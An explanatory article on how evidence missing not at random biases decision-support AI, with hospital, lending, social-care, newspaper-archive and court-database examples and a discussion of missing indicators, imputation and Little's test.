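# Decision-support AI and evidence that is missing not at random

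## What it means for evidence to be missing not at random

Decision-support systems, called advisors here, are computer models whose output informs a choice made by a person or an organisation. They range from risk scores in hospitals and banks to language models that search documents and answer questions. Every advisor works from records, and a long chain of choices, called the recording process, determines which facts reach those records. A doctor may or may not order a test, a clerk may or may not type up a note, and a search may return one report but not another. Missing facts do little harm if they resemble the recorded ones. They cause problems when they differ from the recorded facts in a way that the records can't be used to correct, and statisticians then describe the data as missing not at random.

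Suppose 1,000 patients arrive at a hospital with chest pain. Doctors give 400 of them a perfectly accurate test for heart disease, and 120 (30%) test positive. The hospital will start testing everyone with chest pain if at least 20% of all such patients have the disease. An advisor that has learned from the 400 results estimates the rate at 30% and recommends testing everyone. Whether this is good advice depends mostly on how many of the other 600 patients have the disease, and the advisor has no test results for them.

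### Three ways for a result to be missing

Rubin (1976), in *Inference and Missing Data*, asked when an analyst may ignore the process that makes data go missing, and most of today's vocabulary grew out of the answer. Write $Y=1$ if a patient has the disease, $R=1$ if the doctors test that patient, and $X$ for everything else in the patient's record. Then results can be:

- **Missing completely at random (MCAR):** $P(R=1 \mid X,Y) = P(R=1)$. Testing has nothing to do with the patient.
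- **Missing at random (MAR):** $P(R=1 \mid X,Y) = P(R=1 \mid X)$. Testing may depend on what is in the record but, given the record, not on whether the patient has the disease.
- **Missing not at random (MNAR):** $P(R=1 \mid X,Y)$ still depends on $Y$ after one has taken $X$ into account.

Under MCAR, the doctors' choices were in effect random. The 600 would then have the disease at about the same rate as the 400, which means about 180 more cases and an overall rate of 30%.

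Under MAR, the unseen cases can differ overall from the seen ones, though people often misread it as meaning that the two look alike. Suppose the record also contains each patient's electrocardiogram (ECG), a tracing of the heart's electrical activity, and the doctors decide whom to test by the ECG alone. Of 300 patients with an abnormal ECG, they test 240 and find 96 cases (40%). Of 700 with a normal ECG, they test 160 and find 24 (15%). That adds up to the same 400 tests and 120 positives as before. But the 600 untested patients are now 60 with an abnormal ECG and 540 with a normal one. If each subgroup has the disease at the same rate as its tested counterpart, the untested patients include 24 + 81 = 105 cases, and the overall rate is 22.5%. That rate still justifies testing everyone, but by a much smaller margin than the 30% rate among tested patients suggests.

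The data become MNAR if the doctors also go by how the patient looks and don't write it down. They test anyone who is grey and sweating, whatever the ECG shows, and often send home people who look well. Among patients with the same ECG, the untested ones are then healthier than the tested ones. If the disease is a third as common in the untested patients as in tested patients with the same ECG, the 600 untested patients contain 8 + 27 = 35 cases, the overall rate is 15.5%, and the hospital's rule gives the opposite decision. The bias can also run the other way if the frailest patients are too ill for the test, because the 600 may then be sicker than their records suggest.

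The last two stories differ in what was recorded. If a nurse had typed "grey and sweating" into the file, and that note had accounted for the doctors' choices, the results would be missing at random again. Whether data are missing at random therefore depends on what information a particular advisor has. Data on the same 1,000 patients can be missing at random for an advisor that reads the nurses' notes but not for one that doesn't.

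The definition has a second ambiguity, which *What Is Meant by “Missing at Random”?* (Seaman, Galati and colleagues, 2013) clarified. Rubin's original wording concerns only the pattern of gaps that actually occurred ("realised" MAR), while most later authors mean every pattern that could have occurred ("everywhere" MAR). Two statisticians once argued in print over whether a data set with no gaps was MAR. One said it was, since nothing was missing, and the other said it was not, because high or low values could have gone missing. The everywhere version is the natural one for judging an advisor that will be used on new patients, because it describes how the recording process behaves from one patient to the next.

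MAR matters because of a property called ignorability. The probability of the observed data involves two sets of unknowns: $\theta$, which describes the disease, and $\psi$, which describes how doctors choose whom to test. In general the two are tangled together inside an integral over the missing values:

$$L = \int f(y_{obs}, y_{mis} \mid \theta)\, f(r \mid y_{obs}, y_{mis}, \psi)\, dy_{mis}.$$

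Under MAR the testing term does not involve $y_{mis}$, so it comes out of the integral and leaves $f(y_{obs} \mid \theta)\, f(r \mid y_{obs}, \psi)$. If $\theta$ and $\psi$ are also distinct, meaning that knowing one does not constrain the other, an analyst can estimate $\theta$ from the left-hand factor without modeling the doctors' testing decisions. This result applies to Bayesian and likelihood methods. For inferences about how an estimate would vary over repeated samples, Rubin added the condition that the observed data be "observed at random", which together with MAR amounts to what later authors call MCAR.

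Seaman and colleagues warn that practitioners can take "ignorable" to mean that they can forget some data are missing. In the ECG example, the testing process is ignorable, so an analysis can ignore how the doctors chose whom to test. But it still has to account for the 600 untested patients, because dropping them gives 30% instead of the correct 22.5%.

### Missing outcomes, missing features and missing cases

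In the hospital, an earlier human decision determined which outcomes are missing. Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues named this situation in *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017). In machine learning, a "label" is the outcome that a model learns to predict. The problem arises wherever a decision determines whether its own consequences can be observed. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) uses the example of a court, which learns whether a defendant would skip trial only if a judge releases the defendant.

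D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes encountering this problem while consulting for a company that made very small loans. When the model would have refused someone the human loan officers approved, the repayment record showed whether the borrower defaulted. But when the model would have approved someone the officers refused, there was no loan and so no outcome to check. When an advisor disagrees with the human decision, evaluation under selective labels can therefore reveal its mistaken refusals but not its mistaken approvals.

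A feature can be missing too. The grey, sweating face is private information, because the doctor saw it and the advisor did not. By itself, a missing feature only makes predictions less precise. It is more harmful when combined with selective labels, because the same private information that predicts the outcome also determined whose outcome was recorded. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) works out what can still be known in that situation. For certain measures of error, it can only place an algorithm's performance within a range. To get a single value, it has to assume MAR and that cases of every recorded kind had some chance of selection.

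*Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer, 2026) reports a real version of the chest-pain case. In one hospital's emergency department records, 2,437 visits led within ten days to cardiac catheterisation, an invasive examination of the heart's arteries, and 65,854 led to neither catheterisation nor a stress test. The researchers trained three models on the catheterised patients' ECGs to predict who would need a stent or bypass surgery. They scored the models by AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random patient who had the outcome above a random patient who did not, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Among catheterised patients, the models scored 0.740 to 0.770. Untested patients have no such outcome on record, so the researchers compared their rankings with major cardiac events, including deaths, in the following 30 days. On that measure the models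 scored 0.381 to 0.478, which means that untested patients ranked as safer tended to do worse.

The drop doesn't cleanly measure selection, because the two sets of scores use different outcomes and cardiac events can have causes other than a missed diagnosis. But the change of outcome can't fully explain the drop. Models that the team trained on specific types of heart attack, using patients from another hospital, scored 0.680 to 0.709 on the same untested patients with the same 30-day outcome.

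Selective testing can reverse a model's ranking of patients by risk. Some heart disease doesn't show on an ECG, and a patient with a reassuring tracing gets the invasive test only if something else worries the doctor, often a sign of this hidden disease. In the simulation by Schubert and colleagues, at the strongest level of selection, a patient with the most reassuring ECG has an 81.5% chance of being tested if the hidden disease is present and a 13.5% chance if it is absent. By Bayes' rule, the odds of hidden disease among tested patients with that ECG are then six times the odds among all patients with it, while the odds among untested patients are about a fifth of the overall odds. For the most alarming ECG, the chance of a test is 90% whether or not the disease is present, so testing doesn't change the odds. A model that sees only tested patients correctly learns that a reassuring ECG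 goes with hidden disease in that group, but this association is false outside it.

In the simulation, reweighting the tested patients by their ECGs, the standard remedy if results are MAR given the ECG, did not prevent the reversal. Reweighting by their true probabilities of being tested, which depend partly on the doctor's private information, did prevent it. But a hospital can't look up those probabilities as one can in a simulation.

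Finally, a whole case can be absent. A person with chest pain who stays at home has no row in the hospital's data. A trial that nobody published and a document that a search failed to return are absent in the same way. The hospital can count the 600 blanks in its existing rows, but the number of absent cases may be unknown.

### When one may update on what one sees

This is an instance of a more general question about rational belief. When is it correct to respond to a piece of evidence by ruling out whatever it excludes, keeping the relative odds of everything else, and ignoring how the evidence arrived?

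The Monty Hall puzzle shows that ruling out one option and keeping the relative odds of the others isn't always correct. A car is behind one of three doors and goats are behind the other two. A game-show contestant picks door 1. The host, who knows where the car is, opens door 3, reveals a goat, and offers the contestant a switch to door 2. Ruling out door 3 and keeping the relative odds of doors 1 and 2 wrongly gives odds of 50:50, which would mean there is no reason to switch.

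Put the host's rule into the calculation and the answer changes. Suppose he must always open a door that hides a goat and that the contestant did not pick. If the car is behind door 2, he has to open door 3. If it is behind door 1, he has a choice, and opens door 3 with some probability $q$. Then

$$P(\text{car behind 1} \mid \text{host opens 3}) = \frac{q}{1+q}.$$

With $q = 1/2$ this is one third, and switching doubles the chance of winning. The 50:50 answer is right only if $q = 1$. But a host with $q = 1$ opens door 2 only when the car is behind door 3, so 50:50 is badly wrong whenever door 2 is opened. No value of $q$ makes 50:50 right for both doors the host might open. If the host instead doesn't know where the car is, opens one of the other two doors at random, and happens to reveal a goat, the contestant sees the same door and the same goat as before, but 50:50 is now correct because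 this host was equally likely to reveal that goat whether the car was behind door 1 or door 2.

Heitjan and Rubin (1991), in *Ignorability and Coarse Data*, stated the general condition, which they called coarsening at random. Think of each observation as a set $U$ of possibilities that it leaves open. A rounded number leaves open an interval, and a missing test result leaves open both "disease" and "no disease". The evidence is coarsened at random if

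$$P(\text{observe } U \mid w) = P(\text{observe } U \mid w') \quad \text{for all } w, w' \text{ in } U \text{ that have positive probability.}$$

One may update on evidence as if nothing had been selected if, and only if, that evidence was equally likely under every possibility it leaves open. For patients with the same record, this condition requires doctors to leave the sick and the healthy untested equally often, which is the special case called missing at random (MAR).

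Grünwald and Halpern prove in *Updating Probabilities* that the condition is guaranteed to hold only if the possible observations never overlap. In hospital data they do overlap, since "unknown" covers both "positive" and "negative", so whether the condition holds depends on how the gaps arise. It holds if the instrument is chosen without regard to the state of the world, and the instrument and that state then determine the reading. Assigning tests by lottery meets this requirement, but ordering them after looking at the patient does not. If the process is unknown, one can look for ways of updating that don't depend on it, as *Robust Probability Updating* (2015) does.

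An advisor that treats an omission from a record as uninformative is assuming coarsening at random, even if nobody chose that assumption. When a patient's file doesn't mention chest pain, the advisor should compare how likely such a file would be if the patient had chest pain with how likely it would be if the patient didn't.

### Two completions of the same record

In general, one can't test the assumption on the data. We can see why in the hospital example by setting the ECG aside and considering two accounts of the 600.

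| | Completion A | Completion B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tested, positive | 120 | 120 |
| Tested, negative | 280 | 280 |
| Untested | 600 | 600 |
| Untested, with disease | 180 | 30 |
| Untested, without disease | 420 | 570 |
| Chance of a test if diseased | 40% | 80% |
| Chance of a test if healthy | 40% | 33% |
| Overall disease rate | 30% | 15% |
| Decision under the 20% rule | Test everyone | Don't |

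The hospital can see only the top three rows, which are the same in both completions. In completion A, results are missing at random, while in completion B, doctors are good at spotting who is ill. Both fit the observed data, but they lead to opposite decisions. Without any assumptions about the 600 missing results, the overall rate could be anywhere from 12% to 72%.

Molenberghs, Beunckens and colleagues (2008), in *Every missingness not at random model has a missingness at random counterpart*, proved that this holds beyond small tables. Any MNAR model fitted to incomplete data can be split into three factors: how often each pattern of gaps occurs, how the observed values are distributed within each pattern, and how the missing values are distributed given the observed ones and the pattern. The data can inform only the first two, and the third comes entirely from the modeller's assumptions.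 Replacing the third with a version that follows MAR therefore leaves the fit to the observed data exactly the same. Statisticians do test MAR against particular MNAR models, but the result of such a test is only as reliable as the untestable part of the MNAR model. The same limit applies to selection models, which describe the outcome and the testing decision jointly.

*On Ignorability Beyond Missing at Random* (Morikawa, Kano and Sugasawa, 2026) describes a technical problem with the general recipe from 2008, which fills the gaps using the population that the MNAR model describes. Applied to completion B, where 15% of all patients have the disease, the recipe would assign 90 cases to the 600 untested patients. That still fits the observed data, but it isn't MAR, since doctors would then have tested 57% of the sick and 35% of the healthy. To get a true MAR version, the overall rate has to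 change. Filling in the 600 at the rate found in the 400 tested patients does this and gives completion A. Such a version always exists for data with finitely many possible values, so it is still true that no pattern in the hospital's records could rule MAR in or out.

The same paper studies a condition weaker than MAR under which the usual estimates of population quantities remain valid. This doesn't help the hospital, because the weaker condition is the same as MAR when each case is either complete or has the same single gap. Even where the two conditions differ, the guarantee covers only the population as a whole. The distribution of missing values in a particular group can still be wrong, which is a serious limit for an advisor that makes recommendations about individual patients.

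Molenberghs and colleagues illustrate their theorem with a survey that the Slovenian government ran a month before the December 1990 vote on independence. The aim was to estimate the share of people who would turn out and vote yes, but a fair number of respondents had answered "don't know". Nine models of the don't-knows gave estimates from 0.741 to 0.892. Four of the nine reproduced the observed table exactly but gave different predictions of how the don't-knows would vote. The missing-at-random (MAR) versions of those four all gave 0.892. The actual share was 0.885.

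The paper takes this as support for making MAR the main analysis. But this is only one survey, and the people who answered "don't know" may have been much like the other respondents. The good estimate could be identified because the plebiscite provided a result from outside the survey to compare it with. There is no such result for the 600 patients who went home.

### More of the same data

A larger data set does not remove this bias. Suppose completion B is true and the hospital pools its records with others until it has 100,000 patients, of whom doctors tested 40,000 and found 12,000 cases. The rate among tested patients is still 30%, and the true rate among all patients is still 15%. The 95% margin of error around the 30% figure shrinks from about 4.5 percentage points with 400 tests to about 0.45 with 40,000, but the figure still describes only the patients whom doctors choose to test.

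*Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* compares two surveys of COVID-19 vaccination in India between May and September 2021 with the official count. One survey had a median sample of 25,000 but no probability sampling, while the other had a median sample of 2,700 and a proper survey design. Both overstated uptake, with an average error of 37% in the large survey and 14% in the small one. The missing evidence was people who never entered the sample, so the data had no blank entries to show they were missing.

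The analysis breaks such errors into three parts, and for a simple average they multiply:

$$\text{error} = \rho \times \sqrt{\frac{1-f}{f}} \times \sigma.$$

Here $\rho$ is the correlation, across the whole population, between having the disease and being in the data, $f$ is the share of the population that the data cover, and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the outcome. For completion B, the formula's three terms are about 0.34, 1.22 and 0.36, which multiply to give the 15 points of error. The formula does not include the number of patients, so pooling more hospitals that test the same 40% of patients for the same unrecorded reasons leaves all three terms unchanged.

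## How records come to leave things out

If neither the records nor more of the same records can show whether facts are missing at random, one has to look at how the records were made. A fact reaches an advisor only if an event happens and someone then notices it, measures it, writes it down, digitizes it and gives the advisor access to it. Anyone who uses or judges an advisor can go through these steps in order and ask who decides whether a fact goes further, what that person knows when deciding, and which way the advice would change if the omitted facts were included.

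An analyst can't correct for a decision-maker's private information using the records alone. Even when the size of the resulting bias is unknown, it is useful to work out its direction. For example, a hospital that has good reason to think its doctors test the sicker patients can treat a 30% disease rate among tested patients as an overestimate of the rate among patients in general.

Gurupur, Hooshmand and colleagues (2025), in *Incompleteness of Electronic Health Records*, group the causes of gaps under patients, providers, technology and policy. Patients keep sensitive conditions to themselves, tired staff skip fields, and Belgian hospitals record height and weight inconsistently because their systems have different defaults. The paper estimates that 15–30% of the data for key clinical variables is often missing. Its grouping helps a hospital decide whom to ask to fix a gap. The order of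 the steps by which facts reach the record is more useful for judging an AI's advice, because each step acts only on what the earlier ones let through. If each of five steps passes on 80% of the facts it receives, about a third of the facts reach the record.

### Happening and noticing

An earlier decision can prevent the outcome that a decision-support AI needs to learn from. When a lender refuses a loan, for example, there is no repayment or default to record. If loan officers are good at spotting bad risks, the people they approve are safer than applicants in general, so an AI that learns only from approved loans will underestimate how often applicants would default.

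When the event does happen, someone still has to notice it. Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018), in *Biases in electronic health record data*, note that the date on a diabetes code is the day a doctor diagnosed the disease, which can be long after it began. They also cite research in which doctors recorded far more new cases of depression once screening for it brought a financial reward. Presumably this was because doctors were looking harder for depression, not because it had become more common.

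Even the time of an appointment can affect what a patient's record contains. *Association of Primary Care Clinic Appointment Time With Clinician Ordering* covers 33 practices in two states, where clinicians ordered fewer breast and colorectal cancer screening tests as the clinic day went on, and patients with later appointments were less likely to complete a test within a year. Two patients with the same undetected tumour can therefore have different records because one came in the morning and the other in the late afternoon. An advisor that treats the lack of a cancer diagnosis as a sign of health would underestimate the afternoon patient's cancer risk.

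This omission is easier to correct than most because the appointment time is usually in the record and probably has little to do with who has cancer. But people who book late appointments may differ in ways that the study's adjustments for patient and practice characteristics didn't capture.

### Measuring

The chest-pain example assumed that doctors order tests for the patients who worry them. Agniel and colleagues checked how widely this holds, using the records of 669,452 patients treated at two Boston hospitals in 2005–06. After adjusting for age, sex and race, they found that for 233 of 272 common laboratory tests, knowing whether a patient had the test helped predict whether the patient was alive three years later, even without the test result.

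Patients who had the test were more likely to die for 211 of those 233 tests, and less likely to die for the other 22. These 22 include cholesterol tests and a blood test for prostate disease, which doctors at the two hospitals typically order at routine check-ups. So the direction of the bias can differ between tests within the same hospital, and determining it requires knowing why doctors order each test.

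Doctors ordered a white blood cell count, a common test for infection and other illness, for 227,505 patients. Three years later, 92.9% of them were alive, compared with 95.0% of all patients, which implies a survival rate of about 96% among those who weren't tested. An advisor that estimated three-year mortality from the tested patients alone would get 7.1%, but the rate for all patients was 5.0%.

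The time of a test could predict survival better than its result. Among patients with a normal white cell count at 4 am, 85.4% survived. Among patients tested at 4 pm, 93.0% of those with an abnormally low count survived, as did 91.4% of those with an abnormally high one. Doctors generally see only sick patients in the middle of the night, so a 4 am test is a bad sign whatever the result. Whether the patient was staying in hospital explains only part of this pattern.

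The researchers then compared the result with the timing for every test that had enough repeat measurements. For 174 tests, the result, the timing or both predicted survival better than age, sex and race did. Timing, which here includes the gap since the previous test of the same kind, was a better predictor than the result for 118 of them (68%). Timing may not beat results in a full clinical model, because these models were deliberately simple and used one type of test at a time. But the finding means that a model trained on such records learns a good deal about what doctors were thinking.

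When cleaning data, researchers often drop patients whose records are too thin to analyse, which can make the problem worse. In *Hidden in plain sight*, Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues (2014) studied 10,000 patients who had received anaesthetic services. Patients whom anaesthetists rated severely ill had 5.05 times as many days with laboratory results and 6.85 times as many days with medication orders as those rated healthy. A rule that keeps only full records therefore tends to remove healthy people. Gurupur and colleagues describe a Record Strength Score, which is the proportion of required items present in a record. Requiring a minimum score for inclusion could have the same effect, unless the list of required items accounts for healthy patients needing fewer tests.

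The effects of doctors' testing habits can also be mistaken for biology. *Using routinely collected clinical data for circadian medicine* describes how researchers attributed 24-hour variation in critically ill patients' glucose levels to the body clock. Later work traced at least part of the variation to more intensive sampling of sicker patients.

### Writing it down

A fact can be missing from a record even when a person knows it or could easily find it out. A family history of colorectal cancer, for example, raises a person's risk and can lead to earlier screening, but it gets into the record only if someone asks and the patient knows the answer.

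Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson (2024), in *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities*, analyzed survey data on 77,836 adults in the southeastern United States. Of the Black participants, 5.9% reported a family history of colorectal cancer and 7.2% didn't know whether they had one, compared with 8.4% and 4.4% of White participants. Yet Black participants developed the cancer slightly more often over the next ten years (1.5% against 1.3%). A reported family history multiplied the odds of cancer by 1.74 for White participants but by 0.98, almost no change, for Black participants. The most likely explanation is that many Black participants with no reported history had one.

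A model that ignores race averages across these two groups, so it treats a missing family history as equally strong evidence of low risk for everyone. In this study, such a model underpredicted risk for Black participants and overpredicted it for White participants. When the researchers added race to the model, the share of Black participants in the half of the sample with the highest predicted risk rose from 66.1% to 74.4%. The AUC rose only from 0.606 to 0.613, so comparing the models on overall accuracy would miss the change in who would be screened first.

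Besides family history, the second model picked up a higher baseline risk among Black participants, which accounts for some of that shift. Zink and colleagues attribute the higher risk to several causes, including unequal access to screening. Participants reported their family history in a survey, so the study doesn't directly measure what clinicians write down. However, the researchers cite earlier work in which family history was better known and documented for White patients.

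The main analysis also grouped "don't know" with "no". This is a small case of over-closure, or answering "no" from an incomplete record. The results held up when the researchers separated the two answers, but a hospital whose form has only a tick box for family history can't run that check.

Software increasingly does some of the writing in records. Over half of English local authorities use language models to support social workers, according to *AI tools risk downplaying women’s health needs in social care* (2025), a statement from the London School of Economics. Rickman (2025), in *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, tested what such models leave out. He took real case notes on 617 older people in London and made a male and a female version of each, identical except for gender. Four models then summarised both versions at six lengths, which gave 29,616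 summaries.

In its summaries, Google's 2024 model Gemma used more words about physical and mental health for men than for women (15,065 against 14,391 for physical health). It called men's situations or medical histories "complex" 167 times and women's 105 times. In one pair of summaries, the man's listed delirium, a chest infection and Covid-19, while the woman's mentioned only "health complications". A search for 54 medical terms found only 18 invented diagnoses across all the models' summaries, so the differences came mainly from omissions in the women's summaries. Since councils allocate care by need, an advisor that uses the summaries would tend to recommend too little care for women.

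Meta's Llama 3, from the same year, showed no significant differences by gender. Rickman had also used Llama 3 to clean the notes and swap the genders, so the comparison may not be entirely neutral, but it suggests that this kind of omission is avoidable. *Sex and gender in digital mental health* concludes that choosing a model is a clinical decision. Rickman's study counted words and didn't follow what social workers decided. Both models are now old, but the same method would work on any current model. A council can repair this omission more easily than most omissions, because the full notes still exist and an advisor could read them.

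### Digitising

With paper records, it matters who chose what to scan. *Bias and representativeness in digitized newspaper collections* (Beelen, Lawrence and colleagues, 2022) introduced the Environmental Scan, a method that compares a digital collection with a reference work from the same period. *Whose news?* (Beelen, Lawrence and colleagues, 2025) applied it to the British Newspaper Archive. The reference work was *Mitchell's Newspaper Press Directory*, a guide for publishers and advertisers that listed British newspapers with their prices and declared politics.

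In 2021 the archive contained about 150 billion words but covered only around 20% of the newspaper titles once printed. For almost the whole period from 1846 to 1920, the Liberal share of digitised titles was about 10 percentage points higher than the Liberal share of titles in the directory. Conservative papers were also overrepresented, by a smaller margin, while neutral and independent papers were underrepresented, generally by around 5 points. Early digitisation projects targeted overtly political papers, and later ones, with different partners, moved away from this. Some agreements between libraries and companies let the company select the material, most likely on commercial grounds.

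A historian or language model that relied on this archive would overestimate how partisan the Victorian press was. Scanning loses more of the record. When the researchers listed the words most typical of each kind of newspaper, errors in the machine-read text appeared much more often for Liberal and Neutral newspapers than for the rest, and more often for cheap newspapers than for expensive ones, perhaps because of poor paper and ink. A search can therefore miss words on a page that is in the archive.

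Whether a collection is biased also depends on what it is supposed to represent. Beelen and colleagues found no overall shortage of radical papers relative to the number of titles printed. But few papers were aimed at working-class readers, who made up a large majority of the population. Digitising every surviving page would represent the press fully but public opinion poorly, because that gap arose earlier, when people decided what to print. The directory's compilers also left out several suffragette publications that the archive now counts as newspapers.

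### Granting access

A record can exist in digital form and the advisor may still be unable to reach it. American lawyers mostly search for court decisions in the commercial databases Westlaw, Lexis and Bloomberg Law. In *Missing Decisions*, McAlister (2021) compared their holdings with the federal appeals courts' own counts. Of about 34,000 decisions on the merits in one twelve-month period, roughly 27% were in none of the three databases. In some years the share was as high as 40%. A Westlaw attorney had earlier written that they did not believe any of these courts' decisions were missing, apart from sealed cases.

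The judges who hear an appeal choose whether to issue their decision as an "opinion of the court" or a "judgment". An opinion appears on a free court website, and legal databases pick it up. A judgment can end up behind the paywall of PACER, the courts' electronic filing system, and the databases don't routinely pay to retrieve it. The missing decisions appear to come disproportionately from appeals by people without a lawyer, criminal defendants and noncitizens. *Invisible Adjudication in the U.S. Courts of Appeals* (Kagan, Gill and Marouf, 2018) found that Westlaw held almost none of the immigration appeals studied, and that Lexis lacked nearly half of those from the Ninth Circuit, the largest of these courts. Scientific evidence can go missing in a similar way when journals reject null results or publishers charge for articles.

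The direction of the bias depends on what the user asks the advisor. McAlister opens with *Jones v. Gelb*, in which a prisoner without a lawyer persuaded an appeals court to revive his claim against an officer who had pepper-sprayed him while he was in restraints. None of the three databases has the decision. Without it, an advisor would be too pessimistic if asked whether any court has sided with such a prisoner. But appeals courts reversed fewer than 5% of appeals in the category that includes his, so most of the missing decisions of this kind may be losses for the prisoner. An advisor could then be too optimistic if asked how often such prisoners win.

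*Missing Decisions and the United States Court of Appeals*, a reply to the study, points out that the study calculates the missing share of decisions from summary statistical tables and leaves out one court, the Federal Circuit. Neither limitation casts much doubt on the finding that a large share is missing.

### A table for tracing omissions

The newspaper and court studies could measure their gaps because someone had made a fuller list at an earlier step. The press directory listed papers that nobody later scanned, and the court system listed cases that the databases lacked. Such a list shows how much is missing and sometimes what kinds of items are missing, but often not what the missing documents contain. Kagan and colleagues could see on PACER that a court had decided a case, but they could not always read the decision because many of the files were locked.

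The table below applies the same approach to each step. Readers can adapt it to a particular advisor by copying the headings and replacing the entries.

| Step | Who decides | What they may know that the advisor doesn't | Which way the gap may push the advice | Earlier list to compare with |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The event happens | Whoever can allow or prevent it, such as a lender or judge | Impressions from an interview or hearing | Risk looks too low if they turn away the worst risks | All applications, including refusals |
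| Someone notices it | Patient, doctor or inspector | Symptoms, time pressure, payment for looking | Undetected problems look absent, so risk looks too low | Everyone eligible for screening or inspection |
| Someone measures it | The doctor who orders the test | How the patient looks | Risk looks too high if doctors test the sick, too low if they mostly test people at check-ups | All visits, with or without a test |
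| Someone writes it down | Patient, clinician, or whoever chose the summarising software | Whether anyone asked, and whether the patient knew | Needs or risks look too small for groups with thinner notes | Original notes, or a separate source such as a disease registry |
| Someone digitises it | Archive, funder or commercial partner | Expected demand, copyright, print quality | Favoured sources look more typical than they were | A catalogue or directory from the time |
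| Someone grants access | Court, publisher or database company | How important the document seemed, and what it costs to retrieve | Depends on which results stay out of reach | A docket or register of all cases |

"Unknown" is a reasonable entry in any cell, and it shows whom to talk to next. The rows that need the most attention are those where the decision-maker's private information also predicts the outcome. Several steps may cause errors in opposite directions, as when doctors test mainly the sick but overlook illness in people who rarely come in. There is no reason to expect these errors to cancel.

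Gurupur and colleagues suggest combining expert judgement with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two distributions, to tell random from systematic missingness. The test may show that missing values are unevenly spread, but it can't separate MAR from MNAR, because the two completions of the chest-pain table have the same observed data. The doctors who decided which patients to test may be able to explain why results are missing.

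### Using the gaps or correcting for them

The Boston study shows that the absence of a test can itself predict the outcome, which is called informative missingness. A model builder can use that signal by adding a missing indicator, a variable that is 1 when a value is absent and 0 when it is present. A builder who would rather try to remove the signal's influence usually imputes the value, which means filling the gap with an estimate from the rest of the record. The same choice arises when a language model reads "not measured" in a file, but nobody has decided in advance how the model should treat those words.

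An indicator works well as long as people keep recording things in the same way. Suppose doctors order a blood test for 400 of 1,000 patients with chest pain, and the hospital later learns which of the 1,000 had heart disease. Of the 400 tested patients, 120 (30%) had it, compared with 30 (5%) of the 600 untested patients. An advisor with an indicator learns to estimate a 5% risk for a patient without the test, which is correct and makes good use of the doctors' judgement.

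Then the laboratory's machine breaks down, and for a while nobody gets the blood test. The next 1,000 patients are just like the last, so 150 of them have heart disease. Because none of them has a blood test, the advisor predicts only 50 cases. If the hospital instead starts testing everyone on arrival, an advisor that used only whether a test took place would predict 300 cases. A real model would also use the test results, which would reduce this second error. Imputation makes less direct use of the doctors' choices, so these changes would usually harm it less. But it discards useful information when testing is normal, and its estimates still come from patients whom doctors chose to test.

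The advisor can also change recording habits. Ehrig, Bullock and colleagues (2025), in *Imputation and Missing Indicators for Handling Missing Longitudinal Data*, relay a concern that clinicians may order a test differently if they know that ordering it affects the prediction. They also note that a model may do little more than repeat the doctor's existing suspicion, and cite a model for the early detection of sepsis as an example. Such a model's accuracy on past records would overstate how much it adds to the doctor's judgement.

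Evidence on how much missingness indicators help is mixed. Ehrig and colleagues cite earlier studies in which indicators improved predictions when missingness was informative, and one in which they did no harm when it was uninformative. In their own simulation, they generated records for 250 patients with five visits each, then removed some values, with the chance of removal depending either on the rest of the record or on the values themselves. Models that predicted falls did about equally well with and without indicators, even when the simulated data linked missingness to falls, possibly because the other four visits already contained much of the information an indicator would have added.

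Digitale, Franzon and colleagues (2025), in *Methods for Addressing Missingness in Electronic Health Record Data*, compared methods for handling missing values in the records of 886 children on ventilators in intensive care. They filled the gaps in the real data, then removed values again in 15 different ways. These covered data missing completely at random, missing at random, and missing not at random at three strengths, each with three amounts of missingness. Carrying the last measurement forward gave the most accurate imputations. It also generally led to the best predictions among the imputation methods, by 1.28% on average, and took almost no computing power. Models that accept missing values directly also did reasonably well. The amount of missing data affected performance more than the reason it was missing.

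That last finding covers only a favourable case, so it doesn't show that the distinction between MAR and MNAR is unimportant. The researchers removed predictors and kept every outcome, so there were no selective labels. If outcomes are missing for everyone without a test, an indicator can't help, because the model has no such patients to learn from. They had also filled many of the original gaps by drawing a straight line between neighbouring measurements, which may favour a method that assumes values change slowly. Intensive care staff measure often and tend to measure again when they expect a change, so an old value is a fair guess there, but it could be a poor one in a clinic that sees a patient once a year. Each data set had a single missingness mechanism, so the study didn't test what happens when measurement habits change.

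Many studies test methods under even easier conditions. *Prediction Pipeline Selection for Incomplete Clinical Data via Missingness Fingerprints* (Li, Shen and colleagues, 2026) cites a systematic review of 46 studies of imputation in health records, and 63% of those studies simulated values missing completely at random. This is the least realistic mechanism, since it would require doctors to order tests without regard to the patient. The paper also compares 21 ways of handling incomplete data and predicting from it. A tool that chose among them by the pattern of gaps picked the best one only 20.5% of the time, though no single one of the 21 was best that often. A good result for one method on one hospital's data is therefore weak evidence that the method suits another hospital.

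An indicator makes sense when the advisor predicts outcomes for patients whose doctors will go on ordering tests as before. It is a poor choice when the prediction will change who gets tested, or when the advisor moves to a hospital with different testing habits. A developer can help by reporting how much of a model's accuracy comes from the pattern of measurement alone, as *Routine laboratory trajectories predict organ-level complications in cancer* does for a model that uses 39 kinds of blood measurement. The hospital can then track how often each value is missing each month. A sudden jump, such as one caused by a broken machine, is a reason to stop relying on the indicator until someone finds the cause.

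## Testing whether the unseen cases differ from the seen ones

A hospital that traces how its records arose may find good reason to suspect that its doctors test the sicker patients. Little's test, which Roderick Little published in 1988, is the standard statistical tool for confirming part of that suspicion. It groups cases by which of their values are missing, then compares the averages of the values that remain. If values go missing completely at random (MCAR), those averages should differ only by chance.

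In the chest-pain example where the record includes an ECG, the tracing is abnormal in 60% of the 400 tested patients and 10% of the 600 untested ones. The test statistic is about 286, and any value above 3.84 rejects MCAR at the usual 5% level.

Like any test that uses only recorded values, Little's test can't separate MAR from MNAR. The hospital gets the same 286 whether its doctors choose whom to test from the ECG alone or also from how grey and sweaty a patient looks. Passing the test doesn't rule out MNAR either. If the doctors chose by a sign of disease unrelated to the ECG, tested and untested patients would have similar ECGs and the data would pass.

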